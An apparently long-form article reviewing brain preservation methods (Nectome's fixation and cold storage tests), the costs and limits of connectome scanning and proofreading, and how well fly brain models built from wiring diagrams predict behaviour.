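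Hayworth imaged one pseudo-randomly chosen site in each of four slices of the pig brain. The sharpest volumes were 16 micrometres square and 7 to 33 micrometres deep. The foundation judged the synapses to be as good as those in other glutaraldehyde-fixed tissue used for connectomes. The main flaw was "myelin figures", abnormal clumps of fat inside cells, which didn't seem to interfere with tracing. The foundation published the images and data files, so other researchers can check its judgment.

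This is the most careful test anyone has made of a whole-brain method. However, *Nectome All That I Know* (2026), a detailed account of a visit to the company, reports that Song had volunteered for the foundation before entering the contest, working on its website and fundraising. Hayworth's custody of the samples makes this less of a worry. The test also did not cover a century of storage. Hayworth saw the rabbit's brain go into the cold and come out the next day, and the claim about 100 years rests on physics, because molecules in a glass at −135 °C hardly move.

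### Adapting the method for use after death

The prize-winning method starts while the animal's heart is beating. Doing this to a person would be illegal, even with consent. In Oregon, a terminally ill client has to drink the lethal medication, and preservation can't begin until a medical professional has declared death. Nectome spent years making the method work under those conditions.

The client receives a blood thinner before death. The surgical team then connects its pumps to the large vessels at the heart, which Song found faster than using the arteries in the neck. The surgery has to be fast because the time limit after the heart stops is short. In 2021, it took Song and two assistants 22 minutes on a pig, and Song has since cut it to four and a half. The pumps perfuse the whole body. Washing out the blood, fixing the tissue and adding antifreeze takes about nine hours in a rat.

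In *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* (Song, LaVergne and Wróbel, 2026), three-dimensional images of one pig's occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, appear traceable, and light microscopy shows good preservation across a large area of the cerebellum. The abstract describes "connectomically traceable whole brains", but nobody has traced a whole pig brain, so that claim extends the findings from a few samples to the rest of the organ.

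Unlike likely clients, the pigs were also young and healthy, and they didn't die from the drugs that people in Oregon drink to end their lives. Those drugs can take an hour or more to stop the heart, while breathing slows and oxygen falls. *Nectome All That I Know*, written by a visitor, gives a 45 percent chance that full perfusion will prove impossible in at least a quarter of real cases. This is one informed person's guess, but no experiment has contradicted it yet.

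Nectome also arranged an outside test. Andrew Critch of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was considering a grant to the company, watched Song give a rat a blood thinner, simulate an assisted death, wait five minutes after the rat's heart stopped, and then preserve it. Song put half of the brain in a freezer at −32 °C and the other half in an oven at 60 °C for 12 hours. Critch used a random number generator to pick four slices from each half and took them to an electron microscopy laboratory at Berkeley. After consulting several neuroscientists, he concluded that both halves were traceable and nearly identical. The fund then invested $550,000.

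The random selection is a strength, but the test used only one rat, and a rat's brain is about 50 times smaller than a pig's. The two images Song has published from the test are also flat views of single sections, about 90 nanometres thick. Hayworth had objected to single frames from the cryonics community because a flat image can't show where an axon goes next.

### How long a preserved brain would last

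Nectome now plans to store brains at −32 °C instead of as glass. At that temperature, the antifreeze keeps ice from forming and the brain stays in a thick liquid state. An industrial freezer can maintain −32 °C cheaply, and a power cut would do little harm because the fixed tissue is stable for weeks at room temperature. Storage in liquid nitrogen, at −196 °C, would crack the tissue.

The drawback is that molecules in a liquid still move and react. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) gives the company's estimate that key molecules would degrade by as little as 0.1 percent in about 6,000 years at −35 °C. This projection from chemical theory depends heavily on how much cold slows the reactions involved.

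Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze* converts the oven test into equivalent storage times using the common rule that reactions slow by half for every 10 °C of cooling. By that rule, 12 hours at 60 °C does as much damage as eight days at room temperature or about ten months at −32 °C. If the relevant reactions slow to a quarter for every 10 °C, as some do, the same 12 hours would correspond to more than 400 years at −32 °C. The experiment can't show which rate applies.

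Direct evidence covers only a few decades, but it is encouraging. Garrood and colleagues cite work in which thin sections of fixed brain, stored in antifreeze at −20 °C, could still bind antibodies after more than 20 years, while similar sections refrigerated in ordinary buffer lost this ability within days. Cold storage with antifreeze seems to slow some kinds of damage much more than the simple rule predicts.

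### What a few small blocks can show

The image volumes the foundation published for the pig total less than 100,000 cubic micrometres. A pig's brain weighs roughly 100 grams, so the judges examined about a billionth of it.

The number of sites matters more than this fraction. If preservation had failed in a third of a brain, four sites that the judges picked at random would all look good about 20 percent of the time. If it had failed in a tenth, they would all look good about 66 percent of the time. Ruling out failure in more than 1 percent of the brain with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 randomly chosen sites, all good. Hayworth imaged several other regions, with similar results, but far fewer than 300.

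The four sharpest volumes are also too small to show that long axons survive unbroken. Mouse cortex contains about 4 kilometres of axon per cubic millimetre. If pig cortex is similar, the four volumes together held about 9 centimetres of axon. Even if the judges had followed all of it and found no breaks, the true rate could still have been as high as one break every 3 centimetres. Some human axons are longer than 10 centimetres, and at that rate each would have more than three breaks on average.

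Coarser checks fill part of this gap. Whole regions that received no fixative are usually visible to the naked eye, on a scan or under a light microscope, and Hayworth found no sign of ice damage when the pig's brain came apart. Damage that affects all the tissue, like the shrinkage Slaughter and colleagues found, would show up in almost any electron micrograph. Both kinds of check could miss damage in small, scattered patches, such as the kind caused by blocked capillaries.

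A laboratory could reduce the uncertainty without imaging a whole brain. It could take several hundred tiny samples from random positions, image each one in three dimensions and ask people who don't know the brain's history to trace them. Nobody has yet published such a test for any of these methods.

### Who benefits from the results

Most of the research on preserving whole human brains comes from organizations that would gain from particular findings. Nectome, for example, charges $250,000 to preserve a client. In early 2026 it sold advance purchases for $100,000 and discount cards for $20,000, and a visitor who wrote an account of the company bought two cards. As of April 2026 it had not yet preserved a client. Korosec (2018), in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*, reports that Nectome had taken more than $200,000 in deposits before it had a service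 to sell, and that MIT's Media Lab ended a subcontract with the company after press coverage of its marketing.

Supporters of vitrification have interests too. 21st Century Medicine developed the M22 solution that Alcor uses, and Fahy's work on the human brain was a collaboration with Alcor, according to The Alcor Podcast. McKenzie, who wrote the critical analysis of that work, co-wrote Apex Neuroscience's studies of soaking and perfusion and has argued that people might one day be revived after aldehyde fixation. Anyone can check his main criticism, that Fahy's team hasn't shown traceable tissue, against the published images.

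## Scanning a whole brain

When Hayworth and Seung judged the preserved pig brain, they followed neurons through small blocks of tissue. To map a connectome, a laboratory has to follow them through an entire brain, where one axon may run for centimetres.

### From fixed tissue to a wiring diagram

Technicians first stain the tissue with osmium or another heavy metal. They cut anything much thicker than a millimetre into slabs, which gets harder as brains get bigger. A diamond knife then cuts each slab into slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick, and an electron microscope photographs them. The main alternative, the ion beam that Hayworth used, removes 5 to 20 nanometres at a time. It gives finer depth resolution but destroys every layer. Technicians can re-image slices collected on a silicon wafer if a picture turns out badly, which would matter a great deal when there is only one brain to scan.

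The fastest microscopes split their beam to scan 91 small patches at once. In bursts, they record 3.6 billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts the real rate at 100 to 200 million voxels a second after allowing for repairs and sample changes.

Software then lines up the images, works out which voxels belong to the same cell, and finds the synapses. It makes split errors, which break one neuron into separate pieces, and merge errors, which join parts of different neurons. As *ConnectomeBench* (2025) explains, human experts called proofreaders look for both in a three-dimensional viewer and correct them by hand.

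### Expansion microscopy and barcodes

Electron micrographs show little about a synapse's molecules, but expansion microscopy can show both the molecules and the wiring. When the gel around the tissue swells to 16 times its original width, an axon 50 nanometres wide becomes 800 nanometres wide, which an ordinary light microscope can resolve.

In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used this approach, which they call LICONN, to trace a block of mouse cortex of about a million cubic micrometres. Their software and proofreaders did about as well as with electron microscope images. The team also used antibodies to mark proteins found at excitatory and inhibitory synapses, so the map shows each synapse's type. Another group has labelled more than 20 proteins in one sample. Such labels might reveal the receptors that distinguish a silent synapse from a working one, if the antibodies can still bind to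 those receptors after fixation.

The LICONN block took 6.5 hours to image. A mouse brain is about 500,000 times larger, so the same microscope would need about 370 years. The team used a standard, fairly cheap microscope, and faster ones exist. One system has imaged whole mouse brains in 24 hours per colour, but too coarsely to trace every axon. Resolution is also a problem for X-ray imaging. An international collaboration aims to image a whole human brain at 300 nanometres, which shows cells and long-range pathways but not individual synapses.

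Barcoding could make tracing easier by giving each neuron its own chemical label. If the two ends of a broken axon carry the same label, software can match them without following the stretch between them. The nonprofit E11 Bio uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 proteins, and each neuron makes a different combination. Antibodies then reveal the combination in expanded tissue. In mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with these barcodes than with a single colour, and it matched fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres.

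Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, allow about 260,000 combinations. Twenty-five would allow 33 million, but about 10 million of a human brain's neurons would still have the same combination as a cell they connect to. Many of these cells could be told apart by their positions.

For brain preservation, the more serious problem is that neurons have to make these proteins while they are alive. A person would need gene therapy before death, and the best viruses for delivering it through the blood reach only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. Brains already in storage can't benefit unless natural surface proteins such as protocadherins turn out to work as barcodes.

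### What researchers have mapped so far

John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first connectome in 1986, after tracing the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* by hand. Almost 40 years later, in October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a map of the whole brain of an adult female fly, after proofreading the images it was built from. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that the map required 21 million images.

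A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord) followed in September 2026. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* gives its size as 166,000 neurons. The table compares these maps with those of larger animals.

| Tissue | Neurons | How much people have proofread |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | About 300 | All |
| Female fly, brain | 139,255 | All |
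| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,000 | All |
| Larval zebrafish, whole brain | About 140,000 | In progress |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | About 120,000 | About 1,700 axons by January 2025 |
| Human, 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | About 16,000 | 104 cells at first release |

Even detailed brain maps can miss connections. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*, which covers the male fly's visual system, describes capturing every connection as impossible in practice, because labour is limited and the images have flaws. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) maps another fly's brain and nerve cord. Its proofreaders set a threshold of more than 100 outgoing synaptic links for reattaching loose neuron fragments in the central brain and nerve cord. Smaller fragments could stay detached, and an emulation built from the map would lack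 the connections of any that did.

Several groups are mapping the brains of larval zebrafish. Volunteers can still proofread Fish1, a dataset covering 187,053 cell bodies. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (2025) reports that Fish1 contains 30 million synapses and more than 40,000 neurons with molecular labels. At Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, annotators are spending about 35 person-years on another fish, whose map will come with recordings of its brain activity. *Recurrent networks across inter- and intra- regions*, a 2026 conference abstract from Harvard, also describes a fish whose activity researchers recorded before they mapped its brain. Having both a map and recordings from the same fish lets researchers check predictions based on the wiring diagram.

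The mouse and human maps are much less complete than they look. *ConnectomeBench* says the mouse volume contains about 200,000 proofread neurons, but that figure probably counts cells that software reconstructed. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports over a million corrections by September 2024, but proofreaders concentrated on the cells that particular studies needed. The human sample, which surgeons removed from a patient with epilepsy, is less than a millionth of a brain.

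Two projects in the United States each aim to map up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2 to 3 percent of the whole. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* still described the male fly map as the largest brain map to date, so neither project seems to have finished.

### How much data a brain would produce

A cubic millimetre scanned with voxels 10 nanometres wide contains 100,000 voxels along each side, or 10^15 in total. At one byte per voxel, the images take up a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. Actual scans come close to this. For example, the human sample produced 1.4 petabytes.

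| | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 500 mm³ | 1.0 to 1.4 million mm³ |
| Voxels at 10 nm | 5 × 10^17 | 1.0 to 1.4 × 10^21 |
| Storage at 1 byte per voxel | 0.5 exabytes | 1.0 to 1.4 zettabytes |
| Storage at 2 bytes per voxel | 1 exabyte | 2.0 to 2.8 zettabytes |
| The same after 128-fold compression | About 8 petabytes | 16 to 22 exabytes |

An exabyte is a thousand petabytes, and a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes. The 2025 survey's figures, in the fourth row, are double the simple estimate because the survey allows two bytes per voxel. Uncompressed, one human brain would take up 12 to 18 percent of the world's digital storage, which one estimate put at 16 zettabytes for 2025. The 128-fold compression comes from a method that reportedly leaves the images good enough to trace. Larger voxels would also shrink the data, by about 16-fold at 25 nanometres, but the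 thinnest axons would then be only two voxels wide.

With compression, the data are manageable for a large technology company. Microscope time is a bigger problem. Twenty of the 91-beam microscopes, running continuously at 200 million voxels a second, would take about four years to image a mouse brain. About 30,000 of them would take a decade to image a human brain.

### What tracing errors would do to an emulation

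Even rare errors add up over a long axon. An axon 10 centimetres long crosses 5 million slices that are 20 nanometres thick. If the software made a tracing error once in every million slices, an invented figure, it would follow the whole axon correctly less than 1 percent of the time. To succeed 95 percent of the time, it would need an error rate of about one in 100 million slices.

When a split error cuts an axon, the synapses beyond the cut no longer have a known source. The emulation would have to leave them out or include them as inputs that never fire. These errors would most affect long-range connections, because a long axon has more places where the tracing can break.

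A merge error adds connections that never existed. If the software joins the axons of two neurons, whenever one fires in the emulation, it also drives the other's targets. Some merges are easy to spot because the result has two cell bodies, but a stray branch attached to the wrong neuron can look normal.

An emulation might tolerate many small errors, since two connected neurons often share several synapses. But a split near the cell body can remove all of those synapses at once. Nobody knows how many errors an emulation could contain before the person's memories or character changed.

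Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026) found in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* that simple measures of a whole network level off as proofreaders correct it, which can help laboratories decide when to stop. This rule is sensible for studying how brains are organized in general. It is less useful for emulating a particular person, because a network can have the right overall statistics and still have the wrong connections where that person's memories are stored.

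Tracing errors, unlike the loss of tissue after death, can be corrected, because better software can trace the images again if they survive. But if technicians lose or tear a slice before imaging it, no later program can recover the missing tissue.

### How far AI has reduced the errors

Early teams spent about 11 hours tracing each neuron by hand in a fly's brain. Software now does most of the tracing, and AI is starting to take over the proofreading. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a system that learns from proofreaders' past decisions which fragments belong together. Its developers used it on a fly connectome and added some of its merges to the map automatically. *ConnectomeBench* tests whether general-purpose language models can do the same job.

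The largest reported gain comes from PATHFINDER, which made proofreaders 84 times faster, according to a 2025 preprint by Januszewski and colleagues. It generates many ways of assembling the fragments into neurons, and a second model then picks out the plausible shapes using a larger area of the image. The team tested it on high-quality images, so the gain might be smaller on worse ones. It would probably be much smaller in a brain that had decayed before fixation, because the membranes that the software follows may be missing from the images.

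### What a scan would cost

In 2025 dollars, the worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent larval zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At the zebrafish price, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion.

These totals are probably too low for today's methods, because neurons in larval zebrafish are small and easy to trace. The 35 person-years for Janelia's fish come to about half an hour per neuron, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* reports 44 person-years of proofreading for the male fly, which is about the same per neuron. A proofreader needs about 40 hours for one pyramidal neuron in mouse cortex, and that covers only the part of its axon near the cell body. At $10 an hour, proofreading alone would cost $400 for that neuron.

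Mammals also have more tissue to image for each neuron. A mouse has 10 to 20 times as much brain volume per neuron as a larval zebrafish, and a human has 25 to 50 times as much.

An average of $400 per neuron is too high, because most of a mammal's neurons are in the cerebellum, and many of those are small and simpler than pyramidal cells. A 2023 estimate put proofreading for a whole mouse brain at upwards of $1 billion, or about $14 per neuron. AI could reduce the cost much further. If PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain applied to pyramidal neurons, the time to proofread each one would fall from 40 hours to about half an hour, the same as for a fly neuron. But at half an hour per neuron, a human brain would still take more than 20 million person-years, so a human connectome needs almost fully automatic proofreading.

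Even if proofreading were free, imaging would still be expensive. The survey gives a cost of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour for an advanced electron microscope. At 200 million voxels a second, imaging a mouse brain would cost $0.7 billion to $3.5 billion, and imaging a human brain would cost $1.7 trillion to $8.3 trillion. A dedicated facility would probably pay less per hour, but an affordable human scan would require much faster imaging as well as better software.

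### What it would take to run the model

A finished model takes up much less data than the images used to build it. The survey estimates that simulating one mouse neuron in real time takes 0.3 to 4 million calculations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The low end is for point neurons, which have no internal structure, and the high end is for neurons with five compartments and synapses that temporarily weaken with use. The human figures below multiply these estimates by 86 billion neurons, ignoring differences between mouse and human neurons.

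| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second, point neurons | 2 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^16 |
| Calculations per second, five compartments | 3 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^17 |
| Memory | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes |

One modern AI chip can do enough calculations for the mouse model, but its 288 gigabytes of memory can't hold the model, which would need four to eight chips. The human model would need a very large cluster, such as El Capitan, an American supercomputer with 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, said in May 2026 that a human emulation would take roughly an entire data centre.

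Moving data between chips is harder than doing the calculations. Every two years for the past two decades, processors have become about three times faster, while the connections between them have improved only 1.4-fold. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 chips, using brain scans to estimate the wiring. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, instead of every tenth of a millisecond, could cut the calculations about a hundredfold, though the saving shrinks when many neurons fire at once.

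All these figures assume fairly simple model neurons are enough. Neither version of the model could form new long-term memories. Some researchers think each neuron needs hundreds of compartments, which would increase the computation required roughly in proportion. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 calculations a second, depending on how much of the chemistry matters. The top of that range is more than 500 billion times what El Capitan can do.

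## Brain models built from wiring diagrams

A scan of a brain is useful for emulation only if someone can turn the wiring into a model that works like the original. The best evidence that people can do this comes from the fruit fly, the most complex animal whose whole brain researchers have mapped and proofread.

### How a fly model works

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map. Each one is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, a kind of point neuron whose charge steadily leaks away between inputs. Two equations describe it, with voltages in millivolts and time in milliseconds:

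dv/dt = (−52 − v + s) / 20

ds/dt = −s / 5

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage and *s* is the input arriving through its synapses. Without input, *v* drifts back to its resting value of −52. When it passes −45, the neuron fires and *v* returns to −52 for at least 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, *s* jumps in each neuron it connects to, by this amount:

0.275 × (number of synapses) × (+1 or −1)

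The connectome gives the number of synapses. Whether a neuron excites or inhibits its targets depends on its neurotransmitter, which a program predicts from how the neuron's synapses look in the electron microscope images. In the model, neurons that release acetylcholine excite their targets, and neurons that release GABA or glutamate inhibit them.

By these equations, a spike arriving through one synapse raises the target neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. A resting neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make it fire. Most connections have far fewer, so neurons usually fire only when many inputs arrive close together.

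Every neuron has the same constants, and all but one of these come from earlier studies of flies. The exception is 0.275, the strength of a single synapse. Shiu and colleagues chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, the motor neuron MN9 fired at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's mouthpart. Because the team adjusted the model to produce this basic response to sugar, the response doesn't test the model.

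### Predictions about living flies

The team stimulated model neurons that detect sugar, water and bitter tastes, a fourth type of taste neuron called Ir94e, and 147 touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. They looked at which other neurons fired. Then they used light to switch the corresponding neurons on or off in living flies.

| What the team tested | What the model predicted | What living flies did |
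|---|---|---|
| Switching on each of 106 cell types in the brain's feeding region | 11 types would extend the proboscis | 10 of the 11 did, and so did 4 of the other 95 |
| Switching on Ir94e neurons, whose role in feeding was unknown | They would suppress the response to weak sugar but not to strong sugar | Both predictions held |
| Silencing six cell types while offering water | Fewer flies would extend the proboscis | Five of the six types had this effect |
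| Stimulating two groups of antennal neurons that connect to the same grooming neuron | Only one group would activate it strongly | Only that group did |

Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91 percent were correct. That figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because most of the predictions came from the experiment in the first row, where most cell types cause no movement. Guessing "no movement" every time would have been right 87 percent of the time there, compared with 95 percent for the model. A better sign of the model's quality is that it identified 10 of the 14 cell types that do extend the proboscis, with only one false alarm. In the other tests, it was right 84 percent of the time.

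The grooming result is impressive because no one could have predicted it by counting direct connections. The two groups make 103 and 78 synapses onto the grooming neuron, so both look capable of activating it. But in the model, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that suppress the grooming neuron.

Some of the failures have clear explanations. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, so inhibiting them has no effect. The model therefore missed Phantom, an inhibitory cell type that probably triggers feeding by suppressing another inhibitory cell. It also missed Usnea, which seems to work by releasing neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model leaves out.

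The model also relies on facts that the wiring doesn't contain. For example, experiments on other flies of the same species had shown that glutamate is usually inhibitory. When the team treated it as excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false-alarm rate in the 106-type experiment rose from 1 percent to 16 percent. An emulation of a person would need many such facts about human neurons.

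### Training a model to see motion

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same constants. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to find separate constants for each cell type. They modelled the part of the visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The wiring determined which neurons were connected and by how many synapses, leaving 734 unknown numbers. These set how fast each cell type responds, its resting voltage, and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of connected types.

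The team adjusted these numbers until the model could estimate the direction and speed of motion in videos. They trained 50 models this way and focused on the ten that did best.

The team trained the models without recordings from real neurons, so it could test them against published recordings from 26 studies. Researchers already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more strongly to light getting brighter or darker, and the models' typical prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5 as the cells that detect the direction of motion, and predicted that the neurons feeding into them would not detect it.

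Accurate prediction required both the wiring and the training. With the real wiring and random constants, the models still predicted the preference for brighter or darker light, but they did badly on the direction of motion. When the team supplied only the connections between cell types, not those between individual neurons, even trained models predicted activity poorly.

But a model can do the task well without working like a fly. Real T4c neurons prefer upward motion. In some of the 50 models, the T4c neurons preferred downward motion, and those models did the task almost as well, with an average error of 5.316 compared with 5.297. Researchers could reject the wrong models because someone had recorded from T4c in living flies.

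This method also requires researchers to know what a circuit is for. Detecting motion is an obvious task to train on, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for the part of someone's cortex that stores their childhood memories.

Lappalainen and colleagues also tested when a wiring diagram is most informative, using artificial networks whose true activity they knew. When neurons connected to only 10 percent of their possible partners, models built from the wiring matched the true responses with a correlation of 0.85. At 80 percent, the correlation fell to 0.38. The better result for sparse networks is encouraging because real brains have sparse connections. Adding even rough measurements of synaptic strength raised the correlation above 0.9 in every case, which is a good reason to preserve and measure synaptic strength as well as wiring.

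### Wiring and responses in mouse cortex

Nobody has a complete mammalian connectome to simulate, so the evidence from mammals is less direct. Before mapping the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex described in the previous section, researchers recorded the mouse's brain activity while it watched videos. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports recordings from about 75,000 neurons.

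*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) compared these recordings with the wiring. Neurons that responded to similar visual features were more likely to connect, even when they were in different layers or areas of the cortex. This held after the team accounted for how close the neurons' axons and dendrites came to each other.

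Wiring therefore contains information about function in mammals too. But neurons with similar responses are only more likely to connect, and many don't. This tendency could help a researcher guess what one neuron responds to from what its partners respond to, but a preserved human brain would come with no recordings of neural activity. The tendency may not apply to memories of single events, since Uytiepo and colleagues found that engram cells in the mouse hippocampus didn't preferentially connect to each other.

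### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company whose head of engineering is Philip Shiu, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The announcement, as reposted by the website Human Progress, described the behaviours as "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation* (Nemitz, 2026) repeated the claim that the fly was "a real copy" and not an animation or a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

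Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (10 March 2026) is much more cautious, describing the fly as a combination of existing models.

| Part of the virtual fly | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| How brain neurons respond to taste and dust | Shiu and colleagues' model |
| Vision | Lappalainen and colleagues' model, which has little effect on behaviour so far |
| Which events stimulate which sensory neurons, and how strongly | The company's choices, guided by published experiments |
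| Which brain neurons control turning, walking, grooming and feeding | A few neurons that earlier experiments had linked to each action, with the size of their effect set by hand |
| Leg movements | Controllers that other researchers had trained to imitate real flies, slightly modified |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, a published physics model with 87 joints |

The company compares its method to predicting what a car will do from the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake. In this comparison, the connectome model operates the controls, and the trained software moves the legs. The virtual fly uses only a few of the more than 1,000 descending neurons that carry signals from a real fly's brain to its body. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, the leg movements are a simulation, because they look like a fly's but have different causes. The brain model is closer to an attempt at emulation,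 though a crude one.

According to the announcement, the brain model also predicted motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy. That figure matches the experiment on 106 cell types, but the accuracy for all the tests was 91 percent.

The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Srinivas Turaga, who co-wrote the visual model that Eon used, said any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington illustrated the problem with a "digital sphinx". After they connected a model of a roundworm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two, the fly walked.

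This criticism applies only partly to Eon's fly, at least as the company describes it. The sphinx's training took place in the network that linked its brain to its legs. Eon set the fly's links by hand and used a separate walking controller, so the fly's walking is almost no evidence about its brain model. The wiring may still determine when the fly turns, grooms or eats.

A comparison with a randomly wired brain would help settle this, but outsiders can't run one because Eon made its claims without releasing a paper or code, as a reviewer of *The digital sphinx* pointed out. The reviewer noted that Brunton's team had not tried replacing the worm's network with a random one either.

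Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that the fly "is not a full blown copy" and suggested calling it a "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead. Eon also warns in its account against treating the result as proof that structure alone can recover everything a fly does.

More demonstrations followed in September 2026, when the map of the male fly's nervous system came out. One appeared to show a fly brain playing Beat Saber, a virtual reality rhythm game, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reports that its creator had trained it on a single song and that it barely used its visual input. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used reinforcement learning to train a network with the connectome's layout to control a fly's body. Such a controller can be useful, but its success is weak evidence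 about the wiring, because many kinds of network can be trained to control walking.

### Comparisons with rewired brains

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) tested their own model with the kind of comparison that Turaga's criticism calls for. They used a 172,433-neuron map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, kept Shiu and colleagues' constants, and connected the model to the NeuroMechFly body through two fixed rules. They also made a rewired version in which each neuron kept the same number of connections but had different partners.

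The team first tested 15 pathways with known functions. Seven worked with the real wiring, failed with the rewired version and met criteria the team had written down in advance. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2 percent of its target's input.

One failure involved the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump. In the model, it didn't activate the motor neuron it controls. In real flies, part of that connection is an electrical synapse, a direct channel between two cells, and the map doesn't include synapses of this kind. When the team added one by hand, the pathway worked in the model.

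They then put 20 simulated flies in nine arenas with 32 odour sources in total. Flies with real wiring reached 95 percent of the sources, rewired flies reached 18 percent, and flies that walked at random reached about 7 percent. This is some of the best evidence that a fly's wiring can support a behaviour without anyone training the model to produce it.

The percentages overstate how much the wiring contributes to this result. The brain model supplies only a number called the valence, which is positive if the neurons that drive approach are more active than the ones that drive avoidance. A hand-written rule then turns the fly by comparing the smell on its left and right and scaling the turn by the valence.

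When Minnick and colleagues removed the mushroom body, the part of the brain where flies learn about smells, the flies found almost nothing. When the team fixed the valence at 1.44 by hand, though, the damaged flies found every source in a smaller arena. The team acknowledges that these experiments don't show that the connectome computes the turn.

The simulated brain activity was also unrealistic. Any odour activated about 68 percent of the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body neurons that encode smells, compared with 5 to 10 percent in real flies. Many of the simulated cells kept firing after the odour was gone. The simulated flies still found the food, so a model can reproduce a behaviour even when its neural activity differs from a real fly's.

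Comparisons with rewired brains can also be unfair, because modellers often adjust the constants until the real wiring works, then use the same constants for the rewired version. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, checked how much this matters in three fly circuits. In a model of odour learning, the real output connections of the Kenyon cells beat a shuffled version by 9 percentage points. The gap was still 9 points when each version had its own best constants. But when Liu allowed only constants consistent with recordings from living flies, the real wiring lost by 9 points.

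At the most realistic setting, the model with the real wiring couldn't learn at all, which suggests that something is wrong with the model. Other results held up in every comparison. For example, the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing needed its real layout to work.

Two other 2026 papers also find that the answer depends on what researchers measure and compare. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* finds that the real wiring's apparent advantage in the fly visual model changed substantially under fairer comparisons. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* concludes that in fly larvae, the number and strength of each neuron's connections determine the overall response, while the exact wiring determines where inputs go.

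Shiu's and Minnick's comparisons could have the same problem, because Shiu's team chose the strength per synapse to suit the real wiring. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, but it did so in every simulation with the real connectome. Tuning seems unlikely to explain a gap that large, but neither team tested this by tuning the shuffled brains.

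### Learning, moods and the individual fly

Synapses in Shiu and colleagues' model never change, so it can't learn. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (Asis, 2026) added a learning rule. In real flies, dopamine that arrives together with a smell weakens the synapses from the active Kenyon cells to the mushroom body's output neurons. Asis let 18,674 of these connections weaken in the same way.

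After 30 pairings of one odour with punishment, the simulated brain's output neurons that drive approach fired 0.3 spikes a second in response to that odour, down from 11.3. Their response to an unpaired odour changed little. The simulated brain then learned a second odour and kept 88 percent of what it had learned about the first.

This took a lot of manual adjustment. The model can't feel pain, so Asis simulated punishment by stimulating 12 dopamine neurons directly. Asis also reversed the sign of 44 neurons that would otherwise have made the model respond similarly to all odours, and strengthened the connections to the Kenyon cells eightfold. Minnick and colleagues added a similar rule, but in their unadjusted network, punishment alone made the flies avoid the odour almost as much as pairing the odour with punishment did. In that network, too many Kenyon cells fired all the time.

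Hormones and internal states are mostly missing too. How a fly responds to a drop of sugar depends on its hunger, arousal and stage of mating. Eon lists all of these among the things its model lacks.

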